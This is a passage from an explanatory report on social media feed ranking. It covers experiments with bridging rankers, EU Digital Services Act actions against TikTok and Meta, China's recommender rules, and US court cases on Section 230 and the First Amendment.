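Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test. They invited researchers to submit new rankers, picked three with help from expert judges, and added two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five to each participant's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, except for a control group that kept the normal ranking. The final sample was 9,386 American adults.

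The five rankers were quite different:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, respect, reasoning and similar qualities.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and fearmongering.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced about a fifth of the feed, its most political posts, mainly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
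- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model thought both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the person's interests.

The table shows each ranker's effects compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes of use per day. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

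| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
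| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The overall fall in polarization, 0.027 standard deviations, is about a seventh of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The polarization index combines two questions, one about warmth towards each party and one about being comfortable with friends from each. On the warmth question alone, the gap between people's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. About half of the overall fall seems to have come from people feeling less positive about their own party, which is not quite what most people want when they hope for less polarization.

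Trust in other people rose slightly. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side, support for political violence, or beliefs about how violent the other side is. Even *Add News* didn't make people better informed, although that was its main purpose.

The experience results came from asking people questions such as whether they had learned something useful on a platform or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* reduced polarization the most but also led to the worst reported experiences. A company that adopted it would be asking its users to accept a slightly less pleasant feed in order to reduce polarization.

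Companies will probably care more about the effects on use. People in the study spent only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the overall increase of 0.32 minutes is roughly a tenth. But that figure is doubtful, because the overall figures for all three platforms are practically identical to those reported for the first two rankers combined, even though *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute. A simple average of the five rankers gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The directions stay the same, but the rise on X is less than half as large. Even this smaller rise counts against the assumption that any move away from engagement ranking must reduce the time people spend on a platform.

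### How far to trust the results

Combining the five rankers made a small effect easier to detect, and the researchers announced in advance that they would do so. But combining them also makes the main result harder to apply, because no platform would run the average of five rankers. Only two of them reduced polarization significantly on their own. The one that also moved toxic posts down did better than plain *Uprank Bridging*, but the difference could be due to chance.

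The experiment wasn't a fair test of the lower-of-two formula either. *Diverse Approval* used the formula to choose posts and had no significant effect on polarization, but it relied on a language model's guesses about each party, which nobody systematically checked. From mid-November it also stopped inserting posts about city or state politics, so it would no longer have added the local news report to anyone's feed.

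The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their browsing on a desktop, but these participants could still see the usual Facebook feed on their phones. This probably made the effects smaller. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and other creators might then post differently, but their design couldn't test this.

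Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and qualified for the study, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People with changed feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so the comparison should be sound, but the people who stayed may be unusually patient. Data collection ran for about six months, but the new rankings started between early September and late October, so people had used them for only three or four months by the last survey.

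The polarization result could be due to chance, because the experiment had ten main outcomes and the lower end of the result's confidence interval (about 0.003 to 0.05) is close to zero. Piccardi's separate experiment makes chance a less likely explanation because it found a change in the same direction, although two researchers worked on both experiments.

### Who should choose the values?

Companies now choose the values in a ranking whenever they set a weight. They have the data to test the results, but they also have a financial interest in the choice. The extension in Piccardi's experiment made people colder towards the other party about as easily as it made them warmer, so a platform owner who wanted more hostility before an election could use the same method.

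Alexandria lets users choose the values instead. Each person can give any of the 78 values a weight between −1 and 1. For each of about 70 posts from the person's For You feed on X, the software multiplies each weight by the post's rating for that value and adds up the results. It then reorders the posts by their totals, but it can't add posts that X has left out.

In an experiment with 257 people, some could choose values from the whole library and others from only one of the six lists it came from. Those with the whole library gave cheerfulness an average weight of 0.47 and accuracy 0.28. The values on offer also affected what people asked for. "Equality" got an average weight of 0.50 from people with a single list, but only 0.07 from people with the whole library, who could choose narrower values such as tolerance or compassion. Whoever writes the list therefore has some power over the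 result. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether a committee should control additions to the library or anyone should be able to contribute.

More choice can also make the effect on the feed harder to notice. In the experiments for *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, people found it harder to tell their value-based feed from X's normal one when they had adjusted several values at once. Like other user controls, these values also do little to help the councillor, because each viewer can set them to zero.

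Experts chose the values in both big experiments. They know more than most people about what can be measured and what has worked before, but that doesn't entitle them to settle political questions. For example, Piccardi's list counts opposition to bipartisanship as a threat to democracy, and a campaigner who refuses to compromise over civil rights might reasonably disagree. Requiring a post to show four of the eight features protects most posts like that campaigner's, but the threshold is also a judgement that someone has to defend.

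Legislators have a better claim to decide for the public, because voters can remove them. But if they set ranking weights directly, they could demote their critics. They could more safely require companies to state their aims, test for certain harms and consult the people affected.

Citizens' assemblies avoid some of these problems. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and impartial facilitators help them hear and discuss evidence. Ovadya and Thorburn cite Irish assemblies on abortion and a French one on climate policy. Members don't have to seek re-election, and they are no more likely than other people to own shares in the platform. Meta has tried something similar with its community forums, where large groups of people discussed questions such as bullying in virtual reality and the behaviour of AI chatbots, and advised the company, which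 decided how to respond.

Members of an assembly could compare the three bridging formulas on real posts, decide whether a dislike shared by one group should block a post, and say which mistakes they would find worst. Engineers could then turn those decisions into weights and report back on the results. The assembly couldn't sensibly debate the weights themselves, such as whether a reply should be worth five likes or six, and a company may change them every few weeks. A global platform would still have to decide whose citizens to invite. A single worldwide assembly would know little about the town's politics, while an assembly in every country might produce a hundred different rankings, some of them hostile to minorities. And if the company can ignore the assembly's decision without giving reasons, the assembly has no more power than a focus group, even if its members are better informed.

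### Is it manipulation?

Some people will object to a ranking meant to change how they feel, whoever chooses the values. Nearly three-quarters of the participants in Piccardi's study said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, even though it had changed their feelings. They had agreed to take part, but users of a platform that did the same thing might never find out that its ranking was affecting them.

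Part of this objection concerns paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The objection applies to a ranking that hides betting clips from someone who wants to see them. It applies less well to bridging, which mainly aims to protect other people and the political life they share. A company that ranks threats against the councillor lower doesn't have to claim to know what is good for the viewer.

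The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that engagement ranking already favours individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty, and Milli's experiment found that engagement ranking also made readers feel worse about their opponents. This is a good reply to anyone who wants platforms to have no influence at all, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. A newspaper editor has to choose a front page too, but readers would be right to object if the editor secretly chose stories to make them like the governing party.

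When a company ranks a post lower because it contains a threat, it is judging the post, and a reader can look at the post and dispute that judgement. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a different proposal, by Stray, to ask users how warmly they feel towards each political party and link their answers to posts they have just seen. Promoting the posts that left people warmest would be much closer to manipulation, even if the aim is admirable, because a false story that made the other party look kind could do as well as a true one.

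Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that the team moved hostile posts down the feed instead of removing them because "there might be censorship concerns". Participants could still scroll down to these posts, but the extension cut the number they saw by about 90%, so the difference between moving and removing posts was smaller than it sounds.

A company could answer much of the objection by publishing the value, the formula and the measured effects, and by telling people when it changes them. It is harder to decide whether the company should also let people opt out. Someone who doesn't want extra cheerfulness or news in their feed should surely be able to refuse it. But if everyone can opt out of having threats against the councillor ranked lower, the threats will keep reaching the people most likely to act on them.

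## Platform duties to regulators for the effects of ranking

A regulator can hold a company accountable for how its ranking affects everyone, whatever individual users have chosen. If threats against a councillor spread through thousands of feeds, the regulator can ask the company what it knew about the risk, what it tested and what it changed, and can fine it if the answers are inadequate. The regulator can do this even if the councillor has no account on the platform and no user has found and changed a setting.

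The DSA is the most developed law of this kind. It requires very large platforms to investigate the harm their services may do, reduce it, and let outsiders check their work, but it does not specify what platforms should maximise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance.

### The DSA's cycle

1. The company assesses its "systemic risks" (Article 34) at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being, as well as the spread of illegal content. The company has to consider how its recommenders affect each one.
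2. The company reduces the risks (Article 35) with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Testing and changing its recommenders is one of the measures the law lists.
3. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the company has met its duties (Article 37). If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.
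4. Researchers study the risks using the company's data (Article 40). For data that isn't public, they need approval from a national regulator.
5. The Commission investigates suspected breaches. It can demand documents, inspect offices and order a company to explain its algorithms. If it thinks the company has broken the law, it sends preliminary findings, and the company can read the file and reply. Only after that can the Commission issue a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

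| Step | What outsiders can learn | Who controls the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Which risks the company recognises and how it rates them | The company, which writes the report and can cut confidential parts before publishing it |
| Mitigation | Which measures exist, and sometimes how many people use them | The company |
| Audit | Whether a professional auditor accepts the company's account | An auditor that the company hires and pays |
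| Data access | Measurements the company didn't choose to publish | The company holds the data, and a regulator decides which researchers may have it |
| Investigation | A summary of the Commission's case | The Commission, which sees internal documents but publishes few of them |

The public also gets the information late. The first platforms under these rules finished their risk assessments in August 2023 and published them in November 2024. Researchers have been able to request non-public data only since October 2025. A company can object that supplying the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request. Researchers might obtain the results of tests the company has already run, but they can't make it run a new one, such as switching the ranking on for a random group of new users. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found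 that TikTok and Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

### What a risk report leaves out

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how TikTok's 2025 risk report addresses "Concentrated Content", the company's term for content that may become a problem when people see a lot of it. TikTok acknowledges in the report that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm people's well-being, even if every video follows the platform's rules.

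But TikTok rates this risk together with others, including long hours of use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. For the category as a whole, it rates severity as medium-high, harm as likely, and the risk that remains after its countermeasures as medium. Nobody can tell from these ratings how much of the risk comes from the recommender or whether it is worse for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

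TikTok's main countermeasure is dispersion, in which its software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. To support the medium rating, it cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok permits, so the removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also judges its user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they change what those people see.

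TikTok has run the kind of experiment that could supply better evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. The company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the missing changes caused his death. But comparing the control group with other users could have shown how much the changes reduced exposure, the figure a reader of the risk report would most want.

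### Why code and general explanations fall short

In an invented example, two platforms each have a million teenage users who watch 200 videos a day, and 2% of the videos on each platform are about sadness:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sad videos a day for 10,000 of the teenagers | 4 each | 120 each |
| Sad videos a day for the other 990,000 | 4 each | About 2.8 each |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

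The average is the same, but 10,000 teenagers on the second platform spend more than half their viewing on sadness. The two companies could publish identical ranking formulas, because the difference may lie in what their models have learned about each person. Both could also truthfully tell users that they recommend videos like the ones people have watched. To tell the platforms apart, a regulator needs to know how exposure varies between people and builds up over time. X's published code doesn't provide this information either, because it omits the parameters and the real engagement records.

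The Commission's investigators reached a similar conclusion about TikTok. According to Martin, one official said their testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years developing ways to test platforms, had obtained internal documents and data, and had studied about 20,000 videos. Psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists helped them.

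Commission officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. TikTok can examine the evidence and dispute it, but independent researchers can't check how well the tests were done. The Commission now has much better information for holding TikTok to account, but the public mostly has to trust the Commission.

### The findings on addictive design

TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the company had broken the DSA through the combined effect of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Its reasoning, set out in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), was roughly this:

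1. Constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them in "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.
2. TikTok disregarded signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.
3. Its screen-time tools do little because people can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls take time and skill that many parents lack.
4. So TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender.

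A TikTok spokesperson called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 10 July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. It said that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how the way it optimises reels and stories could encourage compulsive use. It also said that Meta's default time limits for teenagers didn't meaningfully reduce use, because they too are easy to dismiss. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests remedies that include turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can read the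 investigation file and reply in writing.

In *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the law firm Slaughter and May treats that last demand as a challenge to the purpose of a recommender, which it describes as engaging users by finding relevant content. The firm expects creators, advertisers and small businesses that depend on the platforms to suffer first. The worry about small businesses is reasonable, since sellers of niche products lost most in the Alibaba experiment when the company stopped using personal data. But a recommender can be less engagement-oriented and still be personalised. For example, Facebook has already used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts.

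Both sets of findings are only partly about ranking. A platform with a chronological feed can also use infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications, so Meta could accept most of the suggested remedies without changing its ranking weights.

### The rabbit hole case

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 are about ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects that the more a person interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Repeatedly watching videos about losing weight could be a sign of distress as easily as of interest, but Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) explains, with quotations from the full press release, that the recommender treats it as interest.

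Investigators deliberately looked only at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. Each video might be harmless on its own, but officials argued that watching hundreds or thousands of them causes harm, particularly to young and vulnerable people. If they are right, removing videos wouldn't solve the problem, and blaming any one creator would make little sense. TikTok chose the sequence, although viewers' behaviour helped shape it.

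The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor reduced it effectively. It found that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The button worked much better in Kaplan's tests, although the topic sometimes came back when the accounts started watching it again. These results may be compatible, since a person in distress is likely to keep watching, but people outside the case can't check this because the Commission's test methods are secret.

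There is strong evidence that recommenders show people more of what they watch, but it is harder to tell how much harm the repetition adds, because people who already feel sad may look for sad videos. The best evidence would come from a randomised test of stronger dispersion that tracked people's well-being, which TikTok is much better placed to run than the Commission.

TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report. The reply is relevant, but it doesn't address the claim that the controls stop working, and the controls don't help the many people who never use them.

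The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. It also wants regular testing of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find. An official described the case as "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement. Officials said that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had done this before.

Explicit preferences would help someone who watches upsetting videos but would rather not. They wouldn't protect a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for weight-loss videos every day, since the recommender would be following a sincere request. Only a limit that applies whatever the teenager asks for would protect them. Such a limit is paternalistic, and easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for an adult trying to lose weight on a doctor's advice.

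### Preliminary findings are not decisions

None of these findings had led to a final decision by early December 2026. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November findings as the fifth set against TikTok. It complains that the company has so far escaped far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

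The Commission has moved faster before. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards as an interim measure, and TikTok withdrew them within days. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. But the rewards were new and easy to remove, while the For You feed is most of what TikTok offers.

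The Commission has fined X and the marketplace Temu under the DSA. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue check marks and for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data, not for its ranking. The theoretical maximum is far higher, at 6% of global annual revenue. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $200.97 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion. TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, don't publish their global revenue.

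The newest findings, dated 3 December 2026, concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk of such scams remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. If so, a company can assess and report on a risk for four years without reducing it, and the early steps of the cycle accomplish little unless someone is willing to carry out the last one. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

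### Is the law clear enough to enforce?

Julian Morgan, a legal critic who agrees that addictive design is a serious harm, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Commission's case against Meta may not survive in court:

1. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what was expected of it.
2. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, and the DSA doesn't define addictive design.
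3. The Commission could have issued guidelines on how to reduce this kind of risk, after a public consultation, but hasn't done so.
4. So a court may find that Meta and TikTok couldn't have foreseen the duty to switch these features off.

Morgan suspects that the Commission knows this and is using preliminary findings as an opening offer. The final decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, so a similar pace would bring decisions on Meta and TikTok in 2027 or later, followed by years of appeals. A company might prefer to offer a modest redesign, which the Commission could then make binding. That would be quicker, but the two sides would negotiate mostly in private, and the public might never learn why they chose a particular design.

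The legal objection seems strong against the demand to disable infinite scroll by default. It is weaker against the complaint that the companies failed to assess the risk. The DSA's recitals, which help courts interpret it, refer to interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction, and Article 34 expressly lists recommender systems among the things to assess. The objection is weakest in the rabbit hole case, because TikTok had itself identified repeated exposure as a risk and would struggle to argue that a duty to measure that risk was unforeseeable.

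Clearer guidelines would help companies plan and would make the Commission justify its standards before applying them. But platforms could easily satisfy a precise rule, such as no more than five videos in a row on one theme, by inserting an unrelated video after every fifth one. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable because the law has to cover software its drafters haven't seen.

### Two proposals from the Commission

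The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, five days after the TikTok findings. It is a consumer protection law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes several provisions that would affect recommenders or the interfaces around them:

- A ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate people would cover every business that sells to consumers online. Article 25 of the DSA covers only online platforms, so the new ban could reach a film streaming service that hides its off switch.
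- The Commission could add specific designs to a blacklist without a new law.
- It could investigate widespread breaches across the EU itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.
- Businesses couldn't target advertisements by profiling people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

Shortly before publication, Isola expected the act also to require effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Naming these features in law would answer part of Morgan's objection. But the requirement would only let users turn infinite scroll off, while the Commission suggests that Meta turn it off by default. The controls also wouldn't change the ranking objective, so someone who turned off autoplay could still tap through one weight-loss video after another.

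EDRi's complaint about YouTube's off switch shows how much the details of such a control matter. A company could make an autoplay switch just as unattractive unless the law also covered how easy it is to find and what people lose by using it.

Business-side critics object to the timing. Slaughter and May argued in July that the Commission was "jumping the gun" by using the DSA against designs that the coming act was supposed to regulate. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers the proposed 12-month transition short because businesses across the consumer internet would have to redesign their interfaces. It also points out that the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which the act's article on such advertising leaves out.

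The other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, deals with the ranking objective directly, but only for children. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

The word "solely" could let companies comply while barely changing their rankings. Suppose a company adds the predicted "worth my time" ratings to the engagement scores of the three invented posts, but multiplies each rating by only 0.1. The friend's photo then scores 0.50, the partisan attack 1.11 and the local news report 0.51. The ranking no longer relies solely on engagement, but the attack is still first by a wide margin. To prevent this, legislators would have to require a measurable change in what children see, or let a regulator reject a token signal.

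### China's rules and the public

China has regulated recommenders in more detail than the EU, and for longer. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China enforces them with other agencies. They combine several kinds of duty:

- Companies must tell users that they are using a recommender, let them switch it off or choose recommendations that don't target their personal characteristics, and let them delete the interest labels attached to them.
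- Companies may not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. The provisions encourage them to break up runs of similar content, much as TikTok says it does with dispersion.
- Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms and submit a self-assessment. The regulator publishes short summaries, and its first list, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.
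- Companies must promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", and must display suitable content prominently on home pages and in lists of trending topics.

The first two duties resemble European rules and proposals. The last one would be hard to imagine in the DSA, because it tells companies which messages to favour. All of them look alike, however, when they are put to the five accountability questions:

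| Question | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers? | Very large platforms | Companies that provide recommenders in mainland China |
| To whom? | The Commission, whose decisions the courts can review | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| For what? | How they assess and reduce systemic risks | Addiction, users' rights and the official suitability of content |
| On what information? | Risk reports, audits, internal documents and tests | Registrations, self-assessments and inspections |
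| With what consequence? | Fines of up to 6% of turnover, or binding commitments | Warnings, fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under these provisions, and suspension of updates |

A Chinese company is clearly accountable in Bovens's sense, because it has to explain its conduct to a forum that can question, judge and punish it. The fines are small, but the company also has reason to obey because it depends on the state's permission to operate.

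This arrangement is political accountability only if the public has some control over the regulator, because political accountability is owed to the public. Suppose the local news report about unsafe drinking water embarrasses the town's officials, and the platform ranks it low to satisfy its duty to spread positive energy. The company has done what its regulator wanted and can explain exactly why, but the residents are still drinking the water and can't vote out the people who wrote the rule or safely campaign against it. In Bovens's terms, the arrangement curbs the company's power but does not increase popular control, and it may make abuse by the state easier.

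Some Chinese rules still benefit the public. People in China can turn off algorithmic recommendations, and the provisions also protect delivery workers, whose treatment by scheduling software caused an outcry in 2020. Officials who never face a competitive election may still respond to public anger, but they choose which complaints to act on, and the same rules help them limit how far public anger spreads.

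European voters also have only indirect influence over a ranking. Nobody voted on whether TikTok's feed should be less engagement-oriented. Voters elect the European Parliament, which approves the Commission and can dismiss it, and they elect the national governments that choose the commissioners. Most people couldn't name the commissioner responsible. Still, TikTok can ask a court to annul the Commission's decision, a newspaper can investigate whether the secret tests were any good, and Morgan can publicly accuse the Commission of acting for show without expecting the article to disappear from people's feeds.

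## Legal responsibility for ranking and the free speech objection

The European Commission can fine TikTok over its For You feed without first deciding whether the feed is speech. In the United States, that question comes up in nearly every attempt to make a company answer for its ranking. Most of these attempts come from injured people who sue and from states that restrict certain feeds, and they face what looks like a dilemma:

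1. A ranking either is the platform's own speech or isn't.
2. If it is, the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, protects the ranking.
3. If it isn't, the platform has only passed on what other people said, and Section 230 shields it from liability for that.
4. So the platform escapes responsibility either way.

Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar complaint in 2024, which the Third Circuit quoted in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024). He wrote that platforms consider themselves fully responsible for their websites "when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim any obligations when responsibility could lead to liability.

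The argument goes too far, whether or not ranking is speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect everything a speaker says, and newspapers sometimes have to pay damages for false statements they print. A ranking that isn't speech could still be something the company did, since deciding to count a reply as ten likes is an action.

### Why Section 230 exists

Before 1996, an online service that moderated its users' posts risked more liability for them than one that did not. The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) explains why. American law held publishers liable for defamatory statements they published, but held distributors liable only if they knew about the statements. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as a publisher because it screened and edited messages.

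Congress responded with Section 230, which forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The protection can cover even posts the company knows about. Someone sued America Online for being slow to remove defamatory messages, and in 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company because deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post is what publishers do. The shopkeeper from the earlier case could therefore sue the people who wrote the false accusations but probably not the platform, even after complaining to it.

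Section 230 doesn't protect a company from every claim that involves a post. In 2019 the same court refused to give Amazon immunity from a claim that it had sold a defective product. Amazon had published other people's descriptions of the product, but the claim was about the product itself.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how platforms could rank and remove posts. Florida barred large platforms from giving lower priority to posts by or about political candidates. If the councillor had been running for re-election, a large platform could not have moved the partisan attack down the feed. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

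In the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had concentrated on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds and had not considered what the laws would do to other services, such as direct messages. But the majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to those main feeds:

1. Someone who compiles other people's speech is engaging in expression. For this reason, the Court ruled in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print candidates' replies to its criticism.
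2. Facebook and YouTube remove and rank posts partly by their own standards for what they want to discourage.
3. So a law that makes them carry or promote posts they would rather play down interferes with their expression.
4. A government can't justify this by saying that it wants a better balance of political views.

The Court left open how to treat an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own content standards. X's ranking is hard to classify on this basis. X has rules against spam and gore, and if the whole feed counts as one product, those rules may make it expressive. The weighted sum of predicted likes and replies, taken separately, looks much more like the kind of algorithm the Court left undecided. People at X chose the weights, but a large weight on replies favours posts likely to draw replies, regardless of their message.

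*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, concludes that the Court protected only curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. If so, the First Amendment gives more protection to a company that promotes compassionate posts than to one that simply maximises clicks. An American legislature would also find it very hard to impose a bridging formula to balance left and right.

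### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading among children and that several had already died. A district court dismissed the case under Section 230, but in August 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived the claims about TikTok's algorithm:

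1. Section 230 covers only claims about information that someone else provided.
2. According to *Moody*, a company that curates a feed is engaging in its own expression.
3. TikTok chose to put the video in Nylah's feed, and she had not searched for it.
4. So the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 doesn't cover it.

TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*, so the judges didn't have to rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. They added that TikTok might have had a better defence if Nylah had found the video through a search.

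The fourth step doesn't clearly follow from the second. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the *Moody* majority never used the phrase "first-party speech" and was discussing the curation of other people's speech. An anthology can express its editor's taste even though the poems are still the poets' speech. The Third Circuit's ruling also partly recreates the problem Congress wanted to solve, because a service again risks liability by exercising editorial judgement. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) accepts the outcome but not the court's reasoning.

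Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, gave an argument that doesn't depend on *Moody*. Under his approach, TikTok would have immunity for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful. This seems more convincing because it bases responsibility on what the company knew, as people usually do when assigning blame. But it would also give companies a reason to avoid learning which videos are harmful, or to remove anything that draws a complaint.

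The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* says that after *Anderson*, a company gains First Amendment protection as it loses Section 230 protection, and vice versa. That would stop companies from using both to escape liability, the problem Thomas described, but injured people still might not win. A company that loses Section 230 protection because its recommendation is its own speech can still argue that the First Amendment protects that speech.

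### M.P. v. Meta

In June 2015, Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. One of them was the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whose daughter, M.P., was present. She sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had fed Roof racist posts because divisive content gets the most engagement, and that this had helped to radicalise him. She described the algorithm as a defective product.

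The Fourth Circuit ruled for Meta in February 2025. It reasoned that M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured some kinds of content over others. The majority held that sorting and arranging content is part of publishing, as it is when newspaper editors decide what belongs on the front page.

The newspaper comparison explains why ranking might count as publishing, but not why the company should avoid liability. A newspaper is liable for a defamatory front page, and platforms have better protection only because Congress gave it to them.

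| | *Anderson v. TikTok* | *M.P. v. Meta* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person harmed | The child who watched the video | The daughter of a man whom a user killed |
| What the court thought the company did | Spoke for itself by recommending a video | Arranged other people's speech |
| Does Section 230 apply? | No | Yes |
| Result | The claims about the algorithm could continue | The court upheld the dismissal |

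Judge Allison Rushing, dissenting in part, thought Meta could be liable for its "groups you should join" suggestions because they were Facebook's own words. The majority replied that M.P. had never claimed Roof saw those words, and left the question undecided. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reports. The appeals courts therefore still disagree, and a family's chance of getting to trial may depend on where it sues.

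### Separating design from content

The Fourth Circuit's reasoning suggests a rough test for claims about design, which is whether the harm would remain if every post in the feed were a harmless dog video.

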